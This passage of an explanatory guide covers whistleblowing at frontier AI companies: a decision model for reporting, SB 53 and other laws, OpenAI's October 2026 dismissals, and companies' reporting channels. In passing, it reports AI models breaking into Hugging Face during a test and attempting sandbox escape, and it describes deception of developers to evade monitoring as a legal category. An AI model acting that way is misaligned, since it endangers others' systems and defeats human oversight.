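Suppose that *p* is 0.3, *e* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.05. The better choice then depends on *f*:

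| Chance that external disclosure works after the delay (*f*) | Value of internal first | Value of external now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.545 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

In the top row, waiting has no downside, and the employee gets two chances to prevent the harm. In the bottom row, the later disclosure has no net value because its chance of success only offsets its drawbacks. The two choices are equally good when *f* is about 0.12, so internal reporting is better until the delay has removed about 70% of the external channel's chance of working.

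If waiting does no harm, even an almost hopeless internal report is worth making. With *p* at 0.05 and *f* at 0.4, reporting internally first is worth about 0.38, compared with 0.35 for going outside at once. "They won't listen" is therefore a weak reason to bypass the company unless time is short or the report would do damage. Imminent harm, lost evidence and reprisals are better reasons because each can reduce *f*. A captured recipient reduces *p* instead. If *p* is zero, any fall in *f* makes it better to go outside at once.

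A release deadline reverses the answer only if an outsider can do much less after the release than before it. This is true when the company is about to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), because nobody can recall the copies once people have downloaded them. If the company will run the model only on its own computers, it can still withdraw the model or add safeguards later, so *f* may remain fairly high.

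Events other than release can also set the deadline. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, keeping a model internal does not make it safe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so an employee worried about that test would have needed somebody to act before it began. The deadline could equally be the start of a training run or the day a company lets a model work with less supervision. A researcher who objects to the general direction of AI development may face no single deadline and so usually has time to report internally.

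The model leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Reporting to both at once.** If the two reports would succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 0.58. Subtracting the cost leaves 0.53, far better than either choice in the bottom row. In practice the reports may not be independent, since a company might stop cooperating once it learns that a regulator is involved.
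- **What the internal report adds.** A written refusal could make a regulator more willing to act and so raise *f*. It might also bring out an error in the warning.
- **Doubt about the danger.** The model assumes that the harm is coming. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the employee is right, external disclosure now is worth 0.04 minus 0.05, which is less than saying nothing.
- **The employee's own losses.** A person could include these in *c*, but losing a job isn't easy to express as a fraction of a catastrophe.

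Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely, and an employee under pressure may do it badly, so independent advice would help. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew on cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and recommended that an AI whistleblower programme advise people considering a report.

### How much, to how many and how strongly

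A disclosure can be disproportionate because it reveals too much, reaches too many people or overstates the danger. Judging these separately helps, because an employee might describe the danger accurately but send a regulator far more data than it needs, or publicly exaggerate the danger while revealing very little.

The Global Principles would protect a public disclosure only if it reveals no more than is reasonably necessary to bring the wrongdoing to light. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a company lied about its model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The employee could reveal that the published results are false, hand over the real results, or include the prompts that get past the safeguards. A government tester might need the prompts to confirm the finding, but newspaper readers don't, and some might use them. For each item, the employee can ask whether the recipient could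 still act without it.

The employee also has to consider harm to people outside the company, because the court in *Halet* held that judges should weigh all the harm a disclosure does, not only the harm to the employer. At an AI company, this could include exposing users' conversations or customers' data. But under the Global Principles, someone who also releases irrelevant documents should keep their protection unless the harm outweighs any public interest in the disclosure.

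The right audience is normally the smallest one that can deal with the problem. An employee who starts with a regulator can go to a newspaper later, but nobody can make a published document secret again. A small audience also suits uncertain evidence, because an expert recipient can check it before anyone raises a public alarm. A larger audience is easier to justify if no official has power over the danger, or if the employee thinks the public should decide whether to accept a lawful risk.

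The less an audience knows about AI, the more explanation it needs, so Kumar and Santoro's demand for informative disclosures can conflict with revealing as little as possible. The judges in *Halet* disagreed about how informative the tax returns were. Luxembourg's Court of Appeal thought they added little to an existing debate, and noted that Halet had chosen them because the companies were famous. The European court answered that ordinary people can understand a tax return much more easily than a complex financial structure, and that well-known names helped to illustrate the practice. An AI employee might similarly choose one clear test result over a hundred pages of logs, because it would inform the public better and reveal less.

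The strength of a warning should match the evidence for it. Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5 show that the model sometimes tries to escape a sandbox under adversarial conditions, but not that the company has lost control of it. In a good warning, the employee separates what they saw from what they infer and says how confident they are in the inference.

The European court expects whistleblowers to verify their information as far as circumstances allow, but it does not deny protection merely because a careful whistleblower turns out to be wrong. It has been much less willing to protect people whose allegations rest only on rumour. Devine and colleagues add that a report with some wrong details may still point to a real threat. This is another reason to word a report carefully, since a company can use one exaggerated sentence to discredit the rest.

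### Whether extreme stakes justify any disclosure

Some people will think this care is misplaced if AI could kill everyone. They might argue that even a slight chance of preventing extinction outweighs any harm to the company, so an employee may reveal anything to anyone.

The argument is right that a company's commercial losses matter very little beside such a harm, so *c* in the model of delay falls almost to zero. But this change hardly affects whether to report internally first. With *c* at zero and the other numbers as before, reporting internally first is worth 0.58 against 0.40 if waiting does no harm, and 0.335 against 0.40 if *f* is 0.05. Both rankings are the same as with the higher *c*. A larger catastrophe makes every chance of preventing it more valuable, including the chance that the company will listen.

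A more serious problem is that the same argument would excuse reckless and mistaken disclosures. It depends on how bad the harm would be, so an employee who had misread a test log could use it as readily as one who had read it correctly. It also gives poor results when several people have the same information. Suppose ten researchers see an ambiguous result and nine decide that publishing it would do more harm than good. If each may publish on their own judgement, the tenth can publish it even though the other nine decided against it.

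The argument can be restated in terms of expected harm, so that weak evidence counts for less. This is an improvement, but extinction is so bad that even a tiny probability of it produces a large expected harm. A one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people equals 8,000 lives saved in expectation, which would seem to justify almost any leak. But the leak might also make the catastrophe more likely, by showing attackers how to defeat a safeguard, helping a less careful developer catch up, or making people ignore the next warning. An added one-in-a-million chance of extinction would cancel the expected benefit. Nobody can reliably tell which of two such small probabilities is larger, so the calculation no longer supports disclosure.

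When the stakes are extreme, the law has generally relaxed the requirement to exhaust other channels first but kept other limits. Under section 43H of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996, workers who report a failure of an "exceptionally serious nature" need not have gone to their employer first or have feared reprisals. They must still reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain and must behave reasonably, especially in their choice of recipient. The Global Principles likewise don't require prior reporting when a danger is serious and imminent, but people must still limit what they reveal and reasonably believe that the public interest in the information outweighs the harm from disclosing it.

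This seems the right compromise for AI. The prospect of mass deaths can justify acting quickly, exposing a valuable trade secret or relying on evidence that falls short of proof, if the disclosure gives somebody a realistic chance of preventing those deaths. It would not justify publishing a model's weights to prove that the model is dangerous, because that would give the model to everyone who wanted to misuse it.

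## What the law and contracts protect

Legal protection for a warning depends largely on who receives it. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, the law protects many reports to managers and government bodies but hardly any to journalists or private safety groups. This protection is mostly a right to sue over retaliation, so a company can still dismiss someone and argue about it in court afterwards. Most staff have also signed confidentiality agreements, which a court may enforce unless a whistleblower law overrides them.

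### Managers and government bodies under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The whistleblower provisions recognise four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death, injury or property damage;
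- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A covered employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. They may tell California's attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over them at work, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them.

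It is unclear how many people this covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that anyone working on information security could count, since they help protect the weights from theft. That reading would cover a large share of a company's staff, while a narrow one would cover only the members of the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to choose between the two. Neither reading would be likely to cover the pretraining researcher from the earlier example unless the job included some safety work. The law does not cover contractors, although developers often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

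Employees who are not covered can still use section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law. It protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with the power to investigate. SB 53 leaves this section in place and creates new violations that employees can report under it. A large developer now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework or makes a materially false statement about doing so. Any frontier developer breaks the law if it fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Section 1102.5 protects an engineer with no safety duties who reports any of these violations to the attorney general, but not one who reports a danger that involves no violation.

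### The catastrophic-risk threshold

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

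The figures in SB 53 apply to the size of the possible incident. The law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", so an employee does not have to think the disaster is likely. A court might well accept a 1% chance of a thousand deaths as material, but nobody knows how small a chance it would accept.

LawAI criticises the threshold for excluding a risk of 49 deaths, and for excluding hundreds of deaths that a model might cause in separate incidents. It also notes that a cyberattack under human direction does not count, however large. The danger from Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical cyberattacks on critical infrastructure might therefore not qualify, even if they killed hundreds, because people direct them. SB 53 would still cover a report of the company's false statements if they concerned a catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework.

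SB 53 also uses two standards of belief. To use the anonymous reporting process that large developers must provide, a covered employee needs only to believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation. To sue over retaliation, they need "reasonable cause to believe" it. Good faith requires honesty, while reasonable cause also requires grounds that would persuade a sensible person in the same position. LawAI notes that an employee with an honest but poorly supported fear can therefore properly use the anonymous process, yet has no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them. An employee can reduce this risk by recording the evidence for their belief when they report.

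### How California narrowed the bill

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents and restricted what they could report. In June, a group of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended that the state also protect contractors and third parties. SB 1047, an earlier AI bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected them too. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told the newspaper that he could not recall the details of the late changes.

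Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the result as a balance between protecting the public and protecting trade secrets. He argued that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly against their companies. Wiener stressed that the law protects reports of unsafe practices that break no rule, and he thought this protection was new. San Francisco Public Press found older examples in aviation, motor vehicles and railways, but LawAI agrees that it was an important extension of California's own law.

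SB 53 does not protect disclosures to the press, which weakens the trade-secret argument. A report to the attorney general is exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets before passing it to another agency. A contractor's report seems unlikely to endanger those secrets much more than an employee's would. LawAI offers a better reason for a narrow definition, which is that people who work on safety incidents are likely to make better-informed reports.

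Some criticism of the law goes too far. An employee may report a danger that is still to come, although San Francisco Public Press reported that the harm must usually have happened already. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but those incidents determine which jobs are covered, not what an employee may report. Employees also don't have to prove how much damage a risk would cause, which Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said would take "a crystal ball". They need only reasonable cause for their belief. Still, that may not be very reassuring to somebody deciding whether to risk a career, and it is hard to tell in advance whether an AI failure would injure 20 people or 200.

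### Proving retaliation

A covered employee who sues under SB 53 must show that the protected report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues. When deciding whether to order it, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights.

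This burden of proof is valuable because companies seldom admit to retaliating. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her concerns played no part in her dismissal. She denies the discrimination. An outsider cannot tell which account is right, and a jury might also struggle to decide.

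The remedies are weaker. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) criticized SB 53 for providing legal fees and court orders without spelling out the back pay or compensation typical of whistleblower laws. Luskin expects this to cause long and expensive litigation. California can fine an employer $10,000 for violating its whistleblower protections, while a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. An employee might recover much more than $10,000 in damages by suing, but the fine alone would not deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

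### Legislators, New York law and the federal bill

SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term, and both LawAI and Luskin doubt whether it includes a member of Congress. Section 1102.5 protects evidence given to a public body that is holding an investigation or hearing, so testifying by invitation is safer than talking privately with a lawmaker. Even then, the information must concern a violation of law.

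New York offers better protection. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to SB 53, in December 2025, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The act relies on an existing law, section 740 of the New York Labor Law, to protect whistleblowers. Section 740 covers employees, former employees and many independent contractors. They may report a violation or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and LawAI notes that harm to a single person can be enough. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress and state legislatures.

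New York also requires employees to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body. The exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to the public, a reasonable belief that the employer would destroy evidence, and a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows and will not act. The last exception would help a researcher whose executives have heard the warning and decided to continue.

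The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a manager. It would cover reports of a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. Under this wording, a company might argue that it had recognised the danger and responded appropriately, and the pretraining researcher could expect this argument because the company's leaders openly discuss the risk.

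The bill's remedies are much clearer than California's. An employee who won their case would get their job back with double back pay and compensation, and no contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration first. But the bill was still only a proposal in late August 2026. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical text in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered its best chance of a vote. A draft called the Great American AI Act also contained whistleblower protections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that binding AI safeguards had stalled in Congress by the end of September, after Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so an employee should check its final text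 before relying on these protections.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law passed after the Enron accounting scandal, protects employees of public companies who report securities fraud to a federal agency, a member of Congress or a supervisor. Now that Anthropic is public, its staff should have this protection if they report that the company has misled investors about safety.

### The press and the public in Britain and the European Union

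None of the American whistleblower laws described so far protects someone who takes a concern about AI risk straight to a newspaper. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. British and European laws sometimes protect public disclosure.

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learned about through their work, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Since 2 August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks. A worker may report to a public authority without telling the company first.

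The directive protects disclosure to the public only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The worker has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.
- The worker reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
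- The worker reasonably believes that going to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, perhaps because someone might destroy evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

The condition about irreversible damage could cover a planned release of a model's weights. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law and conduct that defeats that law's purpose, so it gives little protection to someone who thinks a company is too dangerous even though it complies with the law. The directive also works through each member state's national law, so a researcher in San Francisco could report an AI Act breach to the European Commission but would probably have to rely on American law if the company fired them for it.

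The Employment Rights Act 1996, which now contains the protections of the 1998 Act, protects British workers who report that somebody's health or safety is likely to be in danger, even if no law has been broken. The worker must reasonably believe both that the danger is likely and that disclosure is in the public interest. In *Kraus v Penson*, a 2003 case about another kind of wrongdoing listed in the Act, an appeal tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. Under that reading, a researcher who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% might struggle to qualify for protection, though they could argue that smaller harms were likely.

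British workers can sometimes take such concerns to journalists or other outsiders, if they meet further conditions on motive, prior reporting and reasonableness. These rules could matter at Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

All the laws in the table below protect at least some reports to managers. They differ much more over other recipients:

| Law | Does it cover danger without a breach? | Government body | Legislator | Press or public |
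|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, covered employees | Only catastrophic risk | Attorney general or federal authority | Unclear | No |
| California section 1102.5, all employees | No | Yes | If holding a hearing or inquiry | No |
| New York section 740 | Yes | Yes, usually after telling the employer | Yes, usually after telling the employer | No |
| EU directive | No | Yes | Depends on national law | On stated conditions |
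| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes, if harm is likely | Yes, if officially listed for the subject | Members of Parliament, on listed subjects | On stated conditions |
| Proposed federal act | Yes, if the company fails to respond properly | Yes | Yes | No |

### Lawyers and support groups

An employee can usually tell their own lawyer more than they can tell anyone else outside the company. Legal privilege keeps the conversation confidential, and British law expressly protects disclosures made to get legal advice. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

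That immunity depends on a suspected violation, so it may not cover documents about a danger that involves no violation. An employee with such a concern should first describe the problem and let the lawyer decide whether to ask for documents. The company's own lawyers cannot fill this role because their duty is to the company.

Support groups can help someone find a lawyer and think the decision through, but conversations with most of their staff are not legally privileged. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. For example, an employee could ask whether a certain kind of safeguard is normal before a release without naming the model or attaching the test results. Psst, a non-profit for technology workers, has an encrypted "digital safe" where people can leave information for its lawyers,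 who can look for others with the same concern. This could help people like the Boeing whistleblowers, who did not know of one another.

Neither group is a government body, so SB 53 and section 1102.5 do not protect disclosures to them. A first message to a support group is safest if it contains no company secrets and comes from a personal device.

### Confidentiality terms and OpenAI's exit agreements

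A confidentiality agreement forbids a person from revealing private information, such as a test result. A non-disparagement agreement is a particular threat to risk warnings because it can also forbid criticism that reveals nothing private, such as saying that the company is being reckless.

OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements combined the two, and gave departing staff 60 days to sign or risk losing their vested equity. William Saunders, a safety researcher who left that February, later told a Senate committee that signatories could not tell anyone about the agreement. Outsiders might therefore have assumed that a former employee who stayed silent had no complaint.

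Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's terms, which included a promise not to criticise the company. According to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, he had joined hoping that OpenAI would invest more in safety as its systems became more capable, and left because he thought it had not. In May 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from the promise.

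The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission followed in July. It called for the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements with confidentiality terms, fine the company for each improper one, and have it tell current and former staff of their right to report violations. The SEC rule behind the complaint protects only communication with the agency, so it does not stop a company from restricting what a former employee tells a newspaper about AI risk.

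SB 53 has a similar limit. A developer may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report, or from reporting a violation under section 1102.5. A clause like OpenAI's would now be unlawful if it blocked a report to the attorney general, but SB 53 would not stop the company from using it against someone who gave a critical interview. The law does not mention cancelling equity either. An employee could argue that cancelling equity because of a protected report is retaliation. It is less clear whether this would help someone who had already left, because SB 53 refers only to employees, while the federal bill expressly covers former ones.

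### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

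OpenAI says that the three broke its rules on sensitive information and that their views on safety had nothing to do with their dismissals. In a statement that appears in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It called the conduct a significant breach of trust and said that its work requires a high degree of trust. OpenAI has not published the details or named the outside organisation. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company would have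 good reason to protect.

The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information. On 8 October they published a four-page letter to three of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They denied communicating improperly with METR or leaking concerns, which The Information covered on 1 September, about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending or restricting METR's work.

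Each of them also gave an individual account:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said that the company's reason was her access to an executive's e-mail. She said that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it, but they had not done so.
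- Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter said that he had been working across companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something he was not allowed to share. Wang's account suggests that the initial reports, which attributed all three dismissals to sharing information with a safety group, may have been too simple. Her claim should be fairly easy to check against IT records, while checking Korbak's would require the messages and any instructions OpenAI gave him about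 the audit. The company may have legal or privacy reasons for withholding this evidence, but without it outsiders have to take one side's word.

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. It said this was mainly because he had leaked information in a brainstorming document that he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* relates his account, in which the company told him that a separate memo about security was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. If a covered employee proved something similar today, and the memo was a protected report, OpenAI would have to show that it would have dismissed them for the leak alone.

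### Material shared with an outside safety group

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, co-author of the earlier hypothetical about cyberattacks, commented on the dismissals before the researchers published their letter. Bullock had no firm opinion on them, but knew of no law that protects disclosure to an outside AI safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one. California's laws support the view that such disclosure is unprotected, because METR is not a government body and its staff have no authority over OpenAI's employees. New York's law and the proposed federal act also leave out private groups.

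British law comes closest to protecting a private message to a safety group. It has no fixed list of outside recipients for wider disclosures, so a tribunal could consider whether it was reasonable to choose a group that had relevant expertise and would keep the material confidential. The worker would still have to meet the conditions on motive and prior reporting. The EU directive probably wouldn't protect such a message, because it would be neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public.

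The US National Labor Relations Act might help in a few cases. It protects employees who act together over their pay and working conditions, including when they seek outside support, but it excludes supervisors. A complaint that a company punishes staff for raising concerns might qualify, though disclosing evidence about a model's danger to the public would be much less likely to.

The three researchers could have a stronger claim if they had also raised concerns internally. SB 53 would protect a covered employee's report to a manager about a catastrophic risk, even if the same person's messages to METR were unprotected. The employee would have to show that the internal report contributed to the dismissal, and OpenAI could respond with its evidence about sensitive information. The October letter could not support this argument by itself, because the researchers published it after OpenAI dismissed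 them.

An employee who shares material with a safety group could also face a trade-secret claim. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers, but not to safety groups. Removing sensitive details reduces this risk, although the company and the employee may disagree about which details are sensitive.

There is a case for protecting disclosures to qualified evaluators, who may understand a test result much better than a government official would. But the employee could then choose a group that already shared their views, and the group might have no legal duty to protect the material or act on it. A law could address this by approving particular evaluators and requiring them to keep the material confidential.

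Until then, California's attorney general is a much safer recipient for an employee with evidence of a violation. The attorney general had already issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents and risks when news of the dismissals broke. Staff who work with outside evaluators should ask for written instructions, before the audit begins, on what they may share and with whom. More staff will be in this position now that the leading developers have signed an accord with the White House that commits them to independent external auditors.

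## Reporting to managers, hotlines and anonymous company channels

A concern about an AI system usually starts as an ordinary conversation at work, and companies have good reasons to prefer that. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026) calls resolving safety concerns "a high context endeavor". Resolving one requires knowing what a test measured, which safeguards will surround the model and what other teams have found. A colleague may already know this, while a regulator would have to ask. Internal reporting can also be faster, since a manager may be able to rerun an evaluation the same day. It is also more secure, because prompts that defeat a model's safeguards can stay on the company's own systems.

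These advantages are greatest when the company does not yet know about the problem, and much smaller when it knows and has decided to go ahead.

### From the first conversation to the answer

An employee would normally tell a manager first, then the safety lead or whoever else controls the test or the release. A short e-mail afterwards records when the conversation took place. If that doesn't resolve the concern, the employee can use a hotline or go to the compliance office, which checks that the company follows laws and its own rules.

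What happens next depends on the company. OpenAI describes its procedure in the most detail, and sorts reports into "misconduct" and "AI safety concerns".

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with departments such as human resources and agrees on the outcome with "the appropriate manager". The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. After some cases, including complaints of retaliation, the company may check on that person again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

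OpenAI gives a safety concern a review, which it does not consider a formal investigation. Compliance staff consult experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can close the matter if so, or pass it to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board. OpenAI promises to say when the review is over but sets no deadline for finishing it.

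The same facts can count as a safety concern or as misconduct. OpenAI lists non-compliance with its safety framework as a safety concern, but treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies and any violation of AI safety law as misconduct. Since SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to depart from its own framework, an employee who reports a departure should say that it may also be illegal. That gives them a good argument for a proper investigation and an update within 30 days.

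Neither procedure includes an appeal. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) criticised this omission and the lack of a direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. An employee who thinks the answer is wrong therefore has to take the concern to someone else.

### What a usable report contains

Suppose an engineer learns that a team tested an early version of a model for hacking ability but not the version the company is about to release. A usable report would cover five things:

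- **Observation:** The team ran the tests on 4 March, on the early version. The engineer can find no results for the release version.
- **Commitment or risk:** The company's safety framework promises tests on any version that goes to the public.
- **Evidence:** The report names the test logs, says where they are and identifies who ran the tests. It also says that the engineer has not seen the other teams' results.
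- **Requested action:** The company should run the tests on the release version and postpone the release until the safety lead has read the results.
- **Date for a reply:** The engineer asks for an answer by 11 March, because the release is on 18 March and the tests take four days.

If the company has made no relevant commitment, the report has to describe the risk itself by explaining what could happen, how likely it seems and why. Evidence that the decision-makers may not have seen strengthens the report. OpenAI's reviewers ask whether the decision was based on enough information, so a new test result gives them more to act on than a familiar disagreement stated again.

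It is usually better for an employee to say where a document is than to copy it. OpenAI counts taking documents outside its IT system as theft unless the law protects it, so an employee who forwards logs to a personal account could be investigated. They can still keep a dated note of whom they told and when, without confidential details. The company should keep records too. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA*, a guide for lawyers, advises developers to document complaints and investigations, and calls this critical if someone later claims retaliation.

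### The anonymous process that SB 53 requires

The anonymous process that SB 53 requires of large developers must be "reasonable". According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a company that receives a report through it must do two things:

- At least once a month, it must update the reporter on its investigation and on what it has done in response.
- At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company need not share it with that person.

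A company can send monthly updates to someone who reports anonymously only if it can message them without knowing their name. OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line, allows this, and OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that might identify the person reporting.

The quarterly briefing makes it harder for middle managers to suppress a warning, but a report could take almost three months to reach the board, by which time the model may be on the market. If an employee accuses the chief executive, the chief executive loses the right to the briefing, but SB 53 does not specify who should investigate, so someone who reports to the chief executive could still run the inquiry. The law also sets no deadline for finishing the inquiry, so a company could send an update every month without reaching a conclusion.

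LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explain what makes a process "reasonable". It is also unclear whether companies must open the process to staff who are not covered employees. AIWI commended OpenAI for not restricting who can use its hotline, but found that its policy did not mention the monthly updates, the quarterly briefings, the yearly notice of employees' rights or a separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may provide all of these in practice, and the legal duties apply whether or not its policy mentions them. An employee who reads only the policy could still miss an update they are entitled to.

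### How the companies' policies compare

AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels* reviewed the channels that seven frontier developers had publicly disclosed and found that they varied widely in scope, protection from retaliation and the independence of reviews. The table below shows similar differences among six companies, based on published policies and on what companies told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that studies large-scale risks from technology. The institute published the earlier answers in *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) and newer ones, with scores out of 10, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Microsoft entries come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

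| Company | Scope | Anonymity | Independence | Protection | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Hotline with two-way messages | Compliance office coordinates | Staff and contractors, including reports to authorities | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | Published policy covers only breaches of its safety framework | Outside reporting platform | Executive in charge of the framework, or the president if that executive is accused | Bans retaliation; says its contracts do not restrict safety disclosures | 5.7 |
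| Google DeepMind | Says it covers lawbreaking, framework breaches and other safety concerns | Says it has technical safeguards | Says it can investigate senior managers without approval | Says it covers current and former staff, contractors and partners | 5.6 |
| Meta | Code of conduct; AI risk procedure in development | Planned for AI risk reports | AI risk reports will go to executives including the chief AI officer | Code bans retaliation | 4.7 |
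| Microsoft | Concerns about its safety framework | Yes | Framework mentions a risk officer's role without detail | Promises protection from retaliation | Not scored |
| xAI | Says it covers violations of law | Allowed, without specified safeguards | Says it can investigate senior managers without approval | Reports to regulators; names no specific forms of retaliation | 1.0 |

Entries marked "says" are companies' own descriptions of policies that outsiders cannot check. xAI gave its answers before SB 53 took effect and did not complete the 2026 survey, so the scope of its policy may have widened since.

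The Future of Life Institute based the scores on 29 criteria, such as whether a company acknowledges reports within seven days. It gave a zero wherever it found no information, so the scores partly measure how much companies disclose. Meta scored only 2.2 in the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), and much of its rise probably reflects its decision to answer the later survey. The institute also warned that Meta undermines its policy in practice by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

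Small differences in the scores mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Changing the zero to a 10 would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind and almost level with Anthropic.

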